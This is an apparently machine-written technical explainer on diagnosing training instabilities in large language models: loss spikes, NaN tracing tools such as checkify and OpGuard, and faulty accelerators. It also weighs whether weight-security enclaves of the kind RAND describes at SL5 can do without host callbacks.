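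RAND expects SL5 training to take place on a completely isolated network, with at most 50 GB leaving per month and several people approving each transfer. The 550 GB activation from the earlier example would take eleven months to export at that rate, but engineers could save and study it inside the network. If the isolation holds, the host's ability to read a tensor matters much less.

Each of these safeguards covers only part of the problem, which weakens the argument. A signature shows that someone approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is harmless. It also can't stop a compromised operating system from reading the tensor that a harmless callback has just received. Network isolation limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't prevent sabotage inside the enclave. RAND also wants eight independent layers of security at SL5, each of which should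 hold even if all the others fail. Letting the host read tensors because the network is isolated makes one layer depend on another.

How much a ban would improve security also depends on the hardware. If the accelerators can shut out the host, few components have to be trusted, and allowing callbacks weakens that protection considerably. On current chips that rely on a protected virtual machine, much of the host's software must already be trusted, so a ban helps less. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about costly measures at SL4 and SL5, and some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker.

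Permitting only signed callbacks would still make them much less convenient. For SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to code that handles access to the weights, so that several people have time to notice anything malicious. For SL5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the system running, and would forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. An engineer who saw a loss spike could not write a new callback and run it that afternoon, so the team would mostly rely on callbacks written and reviewed before the run began.

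## How do engineers diagnose a loss spike?

Engineers often get past a loss spike without learning what caused it. They restart from a checkpoint and continue if the spike doesn't return. Published accounts of spikes describe more recoveries than diagnoses. Some runs have no spikes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens without one.

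### Deciding what counts as a spike

The loss is noisy and falls as training goes on, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. To count spikes, *K2-Horizon* uses a measure from an earlier model by the same team, *K2-V2* (2025), which compares each loss with recent ones:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. $\text{MAD}_t$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in that window and $m_t$. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians work well because a few extreme losses barely move them.

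A spike episode starts when $z$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example from the 375-billion-parameter run, the loss rose from about 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a $z$ of about 15. The usual fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, so any loss above about 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

The live run's monitor was cruder. Every 30 minutes it read the last 35 minutes of losses and checked for ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. A looser test notified the engineers without restarting the run. The single-step spike above would have triggered neither test. The monitor read only the loss, and because its thresholds were fixed, engineers had to retune them whenever the normal range of the loss changed.

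### Forty rollbacks and no diagnosis

The 375-billion-parameter model trained in two phases on different mixtures of text. In the first phase, of 210,000 steps, *K2-Horizon* counts 83 spike episodes on the path that led to the final model and another 184 on branches that the team discarded by resuming from a checkpoint. The second phase had 71 on the final path and 38 on discarded branches. The discarded-branch counts overstate the number of separate problems, because a spike that returns in every replay is counted each time.

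Most spikes were brief, and half of those in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. Others did lasting damage. One that began at step 84,114 raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back to step 82,001, and the run then got through the same steps normally.

The team usually responded by resuming from the latest checkpoint, which was at most 250 steps back. It rolled back further 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

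The gradient norm predicted spikes at most ten steps ahead. The team modeled the chance that a spike would begin at each step, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. When the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher than usual (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. High values 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. The rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike, so a callback triggered by the gradient norm would probably catch the beginning of a spike but miss whatever led up to it.

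The most persistent episode started near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next four steps. Engineers then rolled back to step 196,000. The run got past the earlier spikes, but new ones appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. It resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and moved on only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately let the monitor return to the same checkpoint without limit, so that repeated failures would lead an engineer to inspect the checkpoint and decide how far to roll back.

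*K2-Horizon* doesn't name a cause, but something in the state saved at step 199,500 probably made the model vulnerable to the text that followed. A random hardware error is unlikely to occur five times at almost the same step. If the replays used the same batches, the text alone can't explain the spike either, because the run later got through that text with slightly different weights. A spike this repeatable is the easiest kind to investigate. Engineers could have rerun about 40 steps with extra logging, but *K2-Horizon* doesn't say whether anyone did.

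### Does the text or the model cause a spike?

In 2022, Google dealt with loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. According to *COPUS* (2026), the run had roughly 20 spikes, and engineers got past them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batches of text that had triggered them. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spikes did not recur when the PaLM team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. A spike therefore seems to need both particular text and a model in a vulnerable state.

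Results from two smaller K2-Horizon models also suggest that spikes don't depend on the data alone. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches at every step, but the smaller one had 509 spike episodes, including discarded ones, and the larger one had 105. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain part of the difference.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model, attributes loss spikes to interactions between the text and the state of the optimizer. So when the training program detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the same text into later batches. The model can then learn from the text once the optimizer's running averages have changed.

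Chen and colleagues studied fast spikes, which appear suddenly and then recover. They provoked these spikes in small models by setting the learning rate unusually high. A tiny share of the tokens accounted for most of each spike. For example, if 0.2% of the tokens in a batch each have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average. Leaving out about 0.2% of the tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well.

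The worst prediction in one spike came in a passage about a war commemoration. The preceding text ended in "Command", and the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model put nearly all its probability on "ible", which resulted in a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss for the same target fell to 12.7. They found no pattern in such tokens that would let a developer filter them out in advance.

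Skipping whole batches didn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but new spikes soon followed. The model's normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, had no adjustable weights. After the researchers added some, the fast spikes disappeared in all five pairs of runs they compared.

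These results shift the emphasis of the PaLM finding from the text to the model's vulnerability. A particular piece of text may set off a spike, but if the model remains vulnerable, another piece will soon do the same. This happened in the K2-Horizon run, where the rollback to step 196,000 only delayed the trouble. It is less clear whether the comparison holds in general, because the experiments used much smaller models and deliberately unstable settings.

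### Rounding errors in the output layer

Chen and colleagues found a more precise cause for a slower failure that they call a time-bomb spike. The run looks healthy for most of its length, and then the loss rises and never recovers.

The problem begins in the output layer, which computes the scores, or logits, for the next-token softmax. The gradients for this layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so a plain gradient step leaves the average logit weights unchanged. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates no longer sum to zero. Over a long run, all the logits can drift in the same direction.

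The drift does harm in bf16 because bf16 rounds large logits more coarsely than small ones. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 2.25, which give probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. If both logits drift up by 200, exact arithmetic would give 202 and 202.25 and leave the probabilities unchanged, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax. Between 128 and 256, however, bf16 can represent only whole numbers, so both logits become 202 and the probabilities become equal.

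The researchers measured this error by recomputing the logits in fp32 from the same inputs at regular intervals and taking the root-mean-square difference from the bf16 logits. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. They then trained 28-million-parameter models with the output layer in different formats. The models with this layer entirely in bf16 failed first, those with the usual mixture of bf16 and fp32 failed later, and those with it entirely in fp32 stayed stable in all five runs. The logits grew in the fp32 models too, which is strong evidence that the rounding caused the failures, not the growth itself.

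Computing the output layer in fp32 is expensive in a large model, but there are cheaper remedies. One is z-loss, which Google introduced with PaLM. It adds a small penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda \left(\log \sum_i e^{x_i}\right)^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are the logits and $\lambda$ is typically 0.0001. The penalty grows as the logits drift upwards, so training pulls them back. Recentering the output weights after every step also worked, as did replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer in this one layer. All three kept the rounding error small. Chen and colleagues caution that they again used unusually high learning rates, so the results may not carry over to spikes in large, ordinary runs.

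### Attention scores

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in JAX on Google's TPUs in 2025. Z-loss didn't prevent loss spikes in that run. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss spiked often for about 70,000 steps but always recovered, and then more serious trouble began.

The engineers had added more measurements by then. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, and much larger values often came before a loss spike. They lowered the clipping ceiling from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400, but the spikes continued. They also saw that the update norm, the size of the optimizer's change to the weights, always jumped before the gradient norm did. From about step 72,200 they clipped any update that was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. This may have made the spikes milder, but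 it didn't stop them. They then accidentally left this clipping off for several thousand steps, which may have made matters worse.

Marin's log of the spikes lists a "Bad Spike" near step 80,000. It was small, but the loss didn't return to its previous level. Skipping the step didn't help. Rebuilding the optimizer's state stabilized the run for only a few thousand steps, and switching to another optimizer also failed after a promising start.

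The engineers finally added QK-Norm to the model's attention computation. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, so it grows when either vector gets longer. QK-Norm rescales both vectors to a standard length before the model takes their dot product. The change raised the loss at first, but the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) likewise concludes that the model needed a change of architecture.

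The engineers inferred the cause from the fact that the spikes stopped after they added QK-Norm. Marin's accounts don't report any measurement of the attention scores themselves. The team also warmed up the learning rate again when it added QK-Norm. The warmup could have helped for a while, but it's unlikely to explain why the spikes didn't return over the next 80,000 steps. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so different settings might also have worked.

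Moonshot AI measured attention scores while training Kimi K2, released in 2025. Its MuonClip optimizer tracks the largest attention score, or logit, in each head, which is one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer. If that logit exceeds 100, the optimizer shrinks the head's query and key weights to bring it back to 100. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens. The method needs only one number per head, but a fused attention program such as FlashAttention must be able to output it.

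Marin used both remedies, QK-Norm and z-loss, in its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says that the team first trained four smaller models, of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the main run's compute. The team added z-loss because of odd gradient norms in these trials. Two weeks into the main run, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reported very little numerical trouble. The model finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026 with both remedies in place, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

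Sometimes the training loss jumps even though the model is fine. Near step 190,000 of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there. The validation loss, computed on text kept out of training, didn't change, which suggested that the cause was in the training text. The program shuffled its data with a simple formula that stepped through the dataset at a fixed interval, and an unlucky interval can put related documents close together. The engineers went back to step 160,000 with a better shuffling method and a cleaner set of mathematical texts, and the shift didn't recur.

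### A few bad experts among thousands

StepFun, another Chinese developer, built its monitoring before it was needed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 4,096 GPUs. Most layers in such a model contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In this model, 42 layers each have 288 routed experts, eight of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

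The GPUs produced nearly six million messages of measurements per step. Each process sent its measurements in the background to a separate server, which combined them once every process had finished the step. This added about a tenth of a second to each step, whereas combining the measurements inside the training loop would have added several seconds and roughly doubled the step's length. The team used the system to investigate three kinds of instability.

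**Rounding in the optimizer.** The Muon optimizer uses repeated matrix multiplications to adjust each update matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. In early experiments, StepFun saw sharp loss spikes from which the model didn't recover. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them, which suggested a numerical fault. Simulations then showed that rounding errors in bf16 could occasionally add up to extreme values during the multiplications. The team switched only this calculation to the more precise fp16, and the spikes stopped. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that the monitoring system helped locate the problem but doesn't specify which measurement helped.

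**Dead experts.** Some experts' outputs shrank towards zero and their weights stopped growing. The router still sent them a normal share of tokens, so its statistics looked healthy. The problem showed up in the norms of each expert's activations and weights, especially as a fall in the smallest norm relative to the median. StepFun identified two contributing factors. The shared expert could dominate the others, so the team recommends an explicit scaling factor to balance them. Requiring every small batch to use the experts evenly could also be too strict, so the team prefers to balance expert use over larger batches.

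**Exploding experts.** In the deepest layers of StepFun's model, the outputs of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while the others stayed normal. Common pairs of tokens seem to have led an expert to specialize, and its output could then grow without limit. The training loss hardly changed, so a monitor like K2-Horizon's would have missed the problem, but the ratio of the largest expert norm to the median revealed it. StepFun first tried shrinking these experts' weights, much as Kimi K2 does for attention, but this only delayed the growth. It then stopped the growth by limiting the activations inside each expert.

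With these fixes, the run had a single brief loss spike in about 17 trillion tokens. StepFun doesn't explain that one.

### Did any diagnosis need a callback?

None of these accounts describes a need to run arbitrary Python on the host, though most don't explain how the values left the accelerators. The table lists the minimum each diagnosis would have required.

| Problem | What pointed to the cause | What engineers had to obtain |
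|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon's repeated spikes | Nothing reported; cause unknown | Only the loss, which triggered the restarts |
| Fast spikes in small models | Losses of individual tokens, with their text | Individual values, which a saved checkpoint can reproduce |
| Time-bomb spikes | Difference between bf16 and fp32 logits | One statistic, after computing the logits twice |
| Marin's 32B spikes | Success of QK-Norm; update norms gave only a warning | A statistic for the warning, and trial and error for the cause |
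| Marin's shift in training loss | Unchanged validation loss | Two losses |
| Odd gradients in Marin's trial models | Gradient norm | One statistic |
| Growing attention logits in Kimi K2 | Largest logit in each head | One statistic per head, from inside the attention calculation |
| Muon's rounding errors | Spikes that vanished on restarting, then simulations | Restarts and separate experiments; no measurement named |
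| Dead and exploding experts | Norms of each expert's activations and weights | A few statistics per expert |

StepFun's system comes closest to a callback, because software on the hosts forwards the measurements to another machine. But the measurements are mostly norms and counts. One activation norm for each of about 12,000 experts would take 48 kilobytes per step in fp32, and the compiled program could return these norms along with the loss.

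Choosing the right statistic in advance is harder. StepFun had already encountered dead experts in an earlier model, and a team that recorded only router statistics would have seen nothing wrong. Marin added much of its instrumentation after the spikes began. In a weight enclave, each addition would have required a newly reviewed and signed program, even just to compute a norm.

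## How do engineers trace a NaN or a wrong result to one operation?

A program can detect a NaN with certainty, unlike a loss spike, but NaNs spread so quickly that their source can be hard to find. In July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped abruptly, and many of the accelerators reported a NaN in the loss. *SIGMA* (2025) describes how a diagnostic system built on language models found the source. The system compared hardware measurements across the machines and identified seven suspects. It then used logs from recent jobs to narrow these to the machine whose abnormal log entries best matched the start of the NaNs. Isolating that machine confirmed the diagnosis.

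This method identifies only the machine. To find the operation, engineers look for the first one whose output contains a NaN although its inputs don't, because most later NaNs result from that one. Sometimes they have to go back further, to the first infinity. In the earlier softmax example, a division produced the NaN because the exponential just before it had overflowed.

MindStudio's *Foundation Model Training Accuracy Debugging Guide*, for engineers moving training to Huawei's Ascend accelerators, explains how to interpret where a NaN or infinity first appears. If it first appears in an operation's output, that operation is suspect. If it first appears in the operation's weights, the gradient in the previous step was probably bad, so engineers need data from that step instead. If it first appears in the input, the tool probably missed an earlier operation.

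### Tools that find the first NaN

JAX has a debugging mode, `jax_debug_nans`, that stops the program when a NaN appears. Outside compiled functions, JAX copies the result of every operation to the host and checks it there. For a compiled function, it checks only the outputs. If an output contains a NaN, JAX reruns the function one operation at a time until an operation produces a NaN.

Rerunning the operations separately is slow, and the second run doesn't execute the same program as the first. A NaN caused by the way the compiler fused two operations may not reappear when they run separately. In that case, JAX prints a warning and continues.

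A second JAX tool, checkify, avoids both the copying and the second run. It rewrites the function to test each result on the accelerator and also return an error value that records the first failed check. The host reads this value after the function returns. The error message gives the operation and the line of Python it came from.

JAX's *The checkify transformation* includes an example in which the NaN arises only in the gradient. The function is $f(x) = x/(1+\sqrt{x})$ at $x = 0$. Its value there is 0 and its true slope is 1, so nothing looks wrong. But JAX computes the slope by the chain rule, which gives

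$$f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{x}} - \frac{x}{(1+\sqrt{x})^2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} .$$

At $x = 0$, the second term is zero times infinity, which is NaN. Checkify reports that a multiplication produced the NaN, even though the original function contains no multiplication. Printing only values from the forward pass would not have revealed the problem.

Testing after every operation with Checkify adds a lot of work to the graph, and the host has to wait when it reads the error value. If the surrounding code never reads that value, the error goes unnoticed.

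PyTorch generates the backward pass automatically, so a faulty backward operation has no line of its own in the engineer's code. PyTorch's anomaly mode helps by recording where the program called each forward operation, according to *Source code for torch.autograd.anomaly_mode*. If a backward operation then produces a NaN, PyTorch raises an error and prints the location of the corresponding forward operation. The mode slows the program and is meant only for debugging.

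Engineers can also attach a forward hook to every layer to test whether the layer's output is finite. In eager mode the layers run in order, so engineers can look for the fault in the first layer that fails. The GPU can run the tests, and the host can read all the results together at the end of the step.

Engineers can also look for the accelerator where a NaN began. PyTorch's *Debugging Environment Variables* (2024) lists a setting, `TORCH_DIST_NAN_CHECK`, that tests the data each accelerator is about to send in an exchange such as an AllReduce. The test can catch a NaN before the AllReduce sum spreads it to every accelerator.

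The tools differ in how much they reveal to the host. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how they work.

| Tool | What it locates | What the host needs to receive |
|---|---|---|
| `jax_debug_nans` | The operation, if the NaN recurs in the second run | Whole tensors |
| checkify | The operation and its line of code | One error value per function call |
| PyTorch anomaly mode | The backward operation and the forward line behind it | A yes or no per backward operation |
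| Hooks that test outputs | The layer | A yes or no per layer, although the hook can read the whole tensor |
| Check before each exchange | The accelerator | A yes or no per exchange |

Only `jax_debug_nans` has to copy whole tensors, so a developer who banned callbacks could still trace most NaNs. Checkify would be the best option under such a ban because its tests are ordinary operations in the compiled graph.

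### Wrong results that are still finite

Many errors never produce a NaN. *LLM-PRISM* tested the common safeguard of skipping any update whose loss is NaN or infinite. The safeguard prevented many crashes, but some faults still left the model much worse. A wrong but finite value looks like any other, so engineers need the correct value to compare it with, which they usually get from a second run.

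Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, compare a program that spreads training over several GPUs with a simpler version that runs on one. Both start from the same weights and process the same data for one step. PyTorch hooks save the inputs and outputs of each layer, along with the gradients, and TTrace assembles the pieces from different GPUs into complete tensors. For a reference tensor $A$ and its counterpart $B$, it computes the relative difference

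$$\frac{\lVert A - B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert} .$$

The two versions add numbers in different orders, so rounding alone makes this difference greater than zero. To estimate the expected rounding difference, TTrace runs the reference program twice, the second time with inputs altered by about one rounding error. It sets each tensor's threshold from how much that tensor changes between the runs. For the two bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted, ordinary rounding differences were about as large as the relative precision of bf16, and the bugs' errors were around 100 times that precision.

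An error in one layer also changes the outputs of the layers after it. TTrace therefore runs a second test that gives each layer the same fresh input in both programs, so errors can't carry over.

One of the bugs made the program look up the wrong token embeddings when it split the embedding table across GPUs. The loss curves of the correct and faulty programs took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. Altogether, it detected 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and a companion library, both widely used NVIDIA training software, and 3 new bugs that NVIDIA confirmed.

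TTrace tests the training code before the real run, on a randomly initialized model small enough for one GPU. It relies on hooks that read whole tensors, but these weights aren't valuable, so a developer could presumably use it outside the weight enclave. It can't diagnose a fault that first appears weeks into a large run.

### Comparing two runs bit for bit

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, dispense with thresholds. Their system, built by ByteDance and the University of Michigan, looks for the first tensor that differs between two runs by even a single bit. They call this approach bitwise alignment. Suppose the two runs pass through matching points $1, 2, \dots, n$, with tensors $T_i$ in one run and $T'_i$ in the other. OpGuard finds the largest $k$ for which

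$$T_i = T'_i \quad \text{for every } i \le k ,$$

and point $k+1$ is where the engineers start looking.

Comparing two runs bit for bit to find a faulty operation only works if correct runs produce identical bits, which they normally don't. In bf16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives exactly 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. Two correct runs can therefore produce different results if they combine the accelerators' gradients in different orders.

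OpGuard removes such differences by fixing the random seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels and the order in which accelerators add their results. It doesn't control the timing of parallel GPU threads, because a correct kernel should give the same answer whichever thread finishes first. Zhou and colleagues treat any change in the answer caused by timing as a bug.

Two versions of a program may split the same calculation into different kernels, so OpGuard compares the tensors that pass between the model's own operations, such as linear layers, normalizations and attention blocks. Any correct version has to produce these tensors, however the compiler arranges the work inside each operation. To find the operations, OpGuard first runs each version for a few steps in eager mode and records which Python operations start work on the accelerator. It then chooses the lowest-level ones that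 belong to the model itself. For a fused attention kernel, OpGuard compares the inputs and outputs but not the attention scores inside.

At each point, OpGuard runs a small kernel before and after the operation to compute a fingerprint, a constant-size hash of the tensor. The kernel splits the tensor's bytes into 32-bit words and combines them with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. With 4-bit words, 0101, 0011 and 1000 combine to 1110. If a fault changes the second word to 0010, the result is 1111. The fingerprint of the 34 MB slice of a layer's output from the earlier example would be 4 bytes.

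Any single flipped bit changes the XOR fingerprint, and about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions goes undetected. A sum is less sensitive because rounding can hide a small change. In tests, corrupting one or two rows of a tensor changed the XOR, while sums and similar statistics often changed only when tens of rows were corrupted.

XOR also misses some changes. It ignores order, so swapping two rows leaves the result unchanged, and two identical changes cancel out. This caused trouble once, in a model with two identical embedding tables. Zhou and colleagues accept the risk because a stronger hash would add more overhead at every point.

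PyTorch's DebugMode can also log a hash for every operation. According to the *debug mode tutorial*, the default hash is a norm, chosen partly because similar tensors get similar hashes. That helps an engineer judge the size of a difference, but it is less suited to detecting one wrong bit. The other option, `hash_tensor`, returns 0 for any tensor whose elements are all the same, so it can't distinguish a tensor of ones from a tensor of twos.

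The fingerprints in the two logs rarely line up one for one, since one version may fuse two operations or run them in a different order. OpGuard uses operations it can identify unambiguously in both logs as anchors. Between anchors, it searches for the best matching that keeps both logs in order, much as a text comparison tool aligns two drafts of a document. It pairs two entries only if they have the same operation, tensor shape, number format, and accelerator.

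Zhou and colleagues tested the matching on nine pairs of logs and identified the expected operation each time, even in a pair where 7.4% of the entries had no match. When two fingerprints differ, OpGuard can confirm the mismatch by comparing the tensors byte by byte.

### Five days, then 15 minutes

ByteDance was training a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs when, after more than 3,000 steps, the gradient norm triggered an alert. Experts spent five days repeating the run with different settings and kernels, and made no progress. The loss was little help because it first differed from that of a good run at step 3,081, and by only 0.00001. The symptoms also appeared at a different step and in different layers each time the run was repeated.

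The fault was in a PyTorch kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which holds one row of weights for each token. The kernel had a race condition, so its result depended on the timing of parallel threads. Rare patterns of tokens caused it to corrupt a few numbers on one GPU. The optimizer wrote the error into the table, the next forward pass read it, and most GPUs held wrong tensors by the time the loss diverged. The error came from the backward pass, while the engineers had been examining the forward pass after it, where the symptoms appeared.

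An early version of OpGuard didn't cover that kernel, so it flagged the next operation that read the damaged table. The engineers then added a one-line gradient hook, which made the results repeatable and confirmed the source. With OpGuard, it took about 15 minutes to diagnose the bug, which had been in PyTorch for seven years.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures that simpler methods hadn't solved. Each time, it led them to the faulty operation or the first operation that used its output. The table shows five of these failures.

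| Symptom | Cause | Manual search | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss diverged after about 3,080 steps | Race in the embedding gradient kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Crash from mismatched tensor shapes | Hardware flipped one bit and sent a token to the wrong experts | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Gradients drifted in attention layers | Kernel read shared memory too early | 4 days | 10 minutes |
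| Run diverged after resuming from a checkpoint | Name collision reset the optimizer's step counter | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Tokens went to different experts than in another framework | The two programs used different histogram settings | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The time savings are probably smaller than they look. The manual times cover the whole period from when a ticket was opened to when a fix was proposed. The OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent viewing and confirming the result, and exclude the repeated run that produced it. Still, several of the manual searches had gone on for days without finding the right part of the program.

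The repeated runs were often short because the first mismatch came in the first step in 13 of the 20 cases. Twelve cases could be reproduced on fewer machines than the original job used. The two hardware faults were much harder to catch because their first mismatches came at steps 4,232 and 4,955. In nine cases the reference was another run of the same program, and in the others it was an older version, a different setting or a different training framework.

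A newly covered model typically produced 2 to 10 harmless mismatches, for example in padding that the model never used. An engineer could dismiss each in two or three minutes and add a rule to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms in the 20 cases once these rules were in place.

They also ran TTrace on the same failures. Most of these had no single-GPU version, so they supplied a multi-device reference run. TTrace flagged 11 of the 20, but on average it narrowed the search only to about 7 modules containing 46 kernels. Its thresholds hid very small errors, and saving whole tensors disturbed the program enough to make some races harder to reproduce. TTrace's developers designed it for a different purpose, so this result mainly shows the limits of using thresholds to trace rare faults.

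OpGuard had mixed results on ten bugs from public software projects. It located eight precisely, including four that had remained unresolved after long discussion.

A lighter version runs continuously during training and checks only the tensors that accelerators exchange. It detected 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed the hardware makers' health checks. Engineers confirmed each one with further stress tests, but they don't know how many faulty machines the lighter version missed.

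### How much monitoring costs, and what happens with less

The continuous version slows training by at most about 1%. For diagnosis, engineers normally use a mode that skips a few trusted operations, such as matrix multiplications, and takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long as ordinary training. Covering every operation takes 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. Saving every tensor in full would take about 3,000 times as long, so a 20-second step would last almost 17 hours. Zhou and colleagues measured the first three figures on jobs of 8 to 512 accelerators and found that the slowdown hardly changed with job size.

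They then weakened the system in five ways and counted how often it still pointed to exactly the same operation as the full version.

| Change | Bugs still located exactly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 40 hand-placed probes instead of automatic coverage | 2 |
| No control of randomness and ordering; differences up to 0.001 ignored | 7 |
| No control of randomness and ordering; differences up to 0.00001 ignored | 10 |
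| Sums instead of XOR fingerprints | 14 |
| A tracer that makes the whole device wait at each point | 16 |

The first row suggests that adding callbacks where engineers suspect a problem often won't identify the exact operation. Even with forty probes, more than most engineers would add by hand, the first visible mismatch was often tens of operations too late. In a separate measurement, hand-labeled points covered about a third of the kernels in a pretraining job, while OpGuard covered 99%. Wide coverage with a small fingerprint was far more useful than detailed access at a few points.

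The last row shows four bugs that the tracer missed because they no longer occurred while it was running. The tracer makes the device wait, which separates operations that would otherwise overlap, and these bugs depended on the overlap. A callback that blocks the accelerator could hide a race in the same way. One that runs in the background should disturb the timing less, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test callbacks.

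The MindStudio guide uses this effect as a diagnostic test. If an overflow disappears when engineers turn on the data-collection tool or force operations to wait for each other, the guide advises them to suspect memory corruption, in which one operation overwrites memory that another is still using. It then recommends collecting data in the background or, if that also hides the fault, adding hooks and prints by hand. Next, engineers compare a tensor from a failing run with the same tensor from a healthy one. Wrong values that fill whole rows, or come in multiples of 2,048, suggest overwritten memory. This comparison needs the tensor itself, because a fingerprint shows that something changed but not where or how.

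### When there is nothing to compare

OpGuard can't locate a fault that both runs share. If a run diverges because the learning rate is too high, an exact repeat will diverge in the same way, and every fingerprint will match. Matching fingerprints would make a race condition or an intermittent hardware fault unlikely, but they wouldn't explain most of the loss spikes described earlier.

The two runs also have to be comparable from the start. In one of the public bugs, a new version of a library prepared the model's inputs incorrectly. The first operation that OpGuard could compare had already received bad data, so OpGuard could report only a consequence of the error.

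Repeating a run on fewer machines can remove the cause of an error. One hardware fault appeared in a job on 1,024 machines but not when the job was repeated on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them. A smaller job also uses memory differently and runs its operations at different times, so a clean repeat doesn't prove the original run was sound.

OpGuard would need changes to run in an enclave that bans callbacks. Its fingerprint kernels run on the accelerator and work inside compiled programs, so a developer could review and sign them in advance. But OpGuard also inserts wrappers into the Python code, and a background thread on each host writes the fingerprints to disk. A developer could instead return the fingerprints as outputs of the graph, and could probably use random weights to choose the comparison points outside the enclave. The byte-by-byte check of a suspected mismatch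 could also run on an accelerator if both tensors were there. A person or program would still have to read part of the tensor to look for patterns in the damaged values.

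## How do engineers find an accelerator that computes wrongly?

The AllReduce spreads one accelerator's silent data corruption (SDC) to every replica, and later checkpoints may include the corrupted values. Engineers then have to find one faulty chip among thousands that all show the same symptoms.

The symptoms can also be intermittent. ByteDance's engineers ran the same job ten times from one checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked in four of the last six, at different steps from before. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SDCs in the Wild* that this pattern led the engineers to suspect the hardware, because a software bug usually appears at the same point each time. They eventually found a defective GPU. The usual sensors are little help, because clock speeds, temperatures and memory-error counts looked the same on faulty and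 healthy GPUs.

### How common are faulty accelerators?

Google's report on the first Gemini models (*Gemini*, 2023) estimated that silent data corruption (SDC) would affect training every week or two. Meta reported six SDC incidents in its 54-day Llama 3 run, according to Altenbernd and colleagues.

The most detailed count comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector called AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of production training. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because AEGIS checks only part of the computation.

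Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss, so engineers who investigated only those failures would have missed the other 15. All 18 came from lasting defects that caused repeated errors on the same GPU, not from one-off events such as cosmic rays. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs, though 18 incidents are too few to be sure of a trend.

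Screening new hardware doesn't catch every fault, because GPUs also wear out. Of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked, a quarter appeared in tests before deployment and another quarter within two months, but 40% appeared only after about a year.

### Why standard hardware tests miss them

Engineers usually look for a bad GPU by taking it out of service and running a stress test, such as a long series of large matrix multiplications. Zheng and colleagues compared three such synthetic tests. The best detected 37.5% of defective GPUs, and the widely used GPU-Burn detected only 20%.

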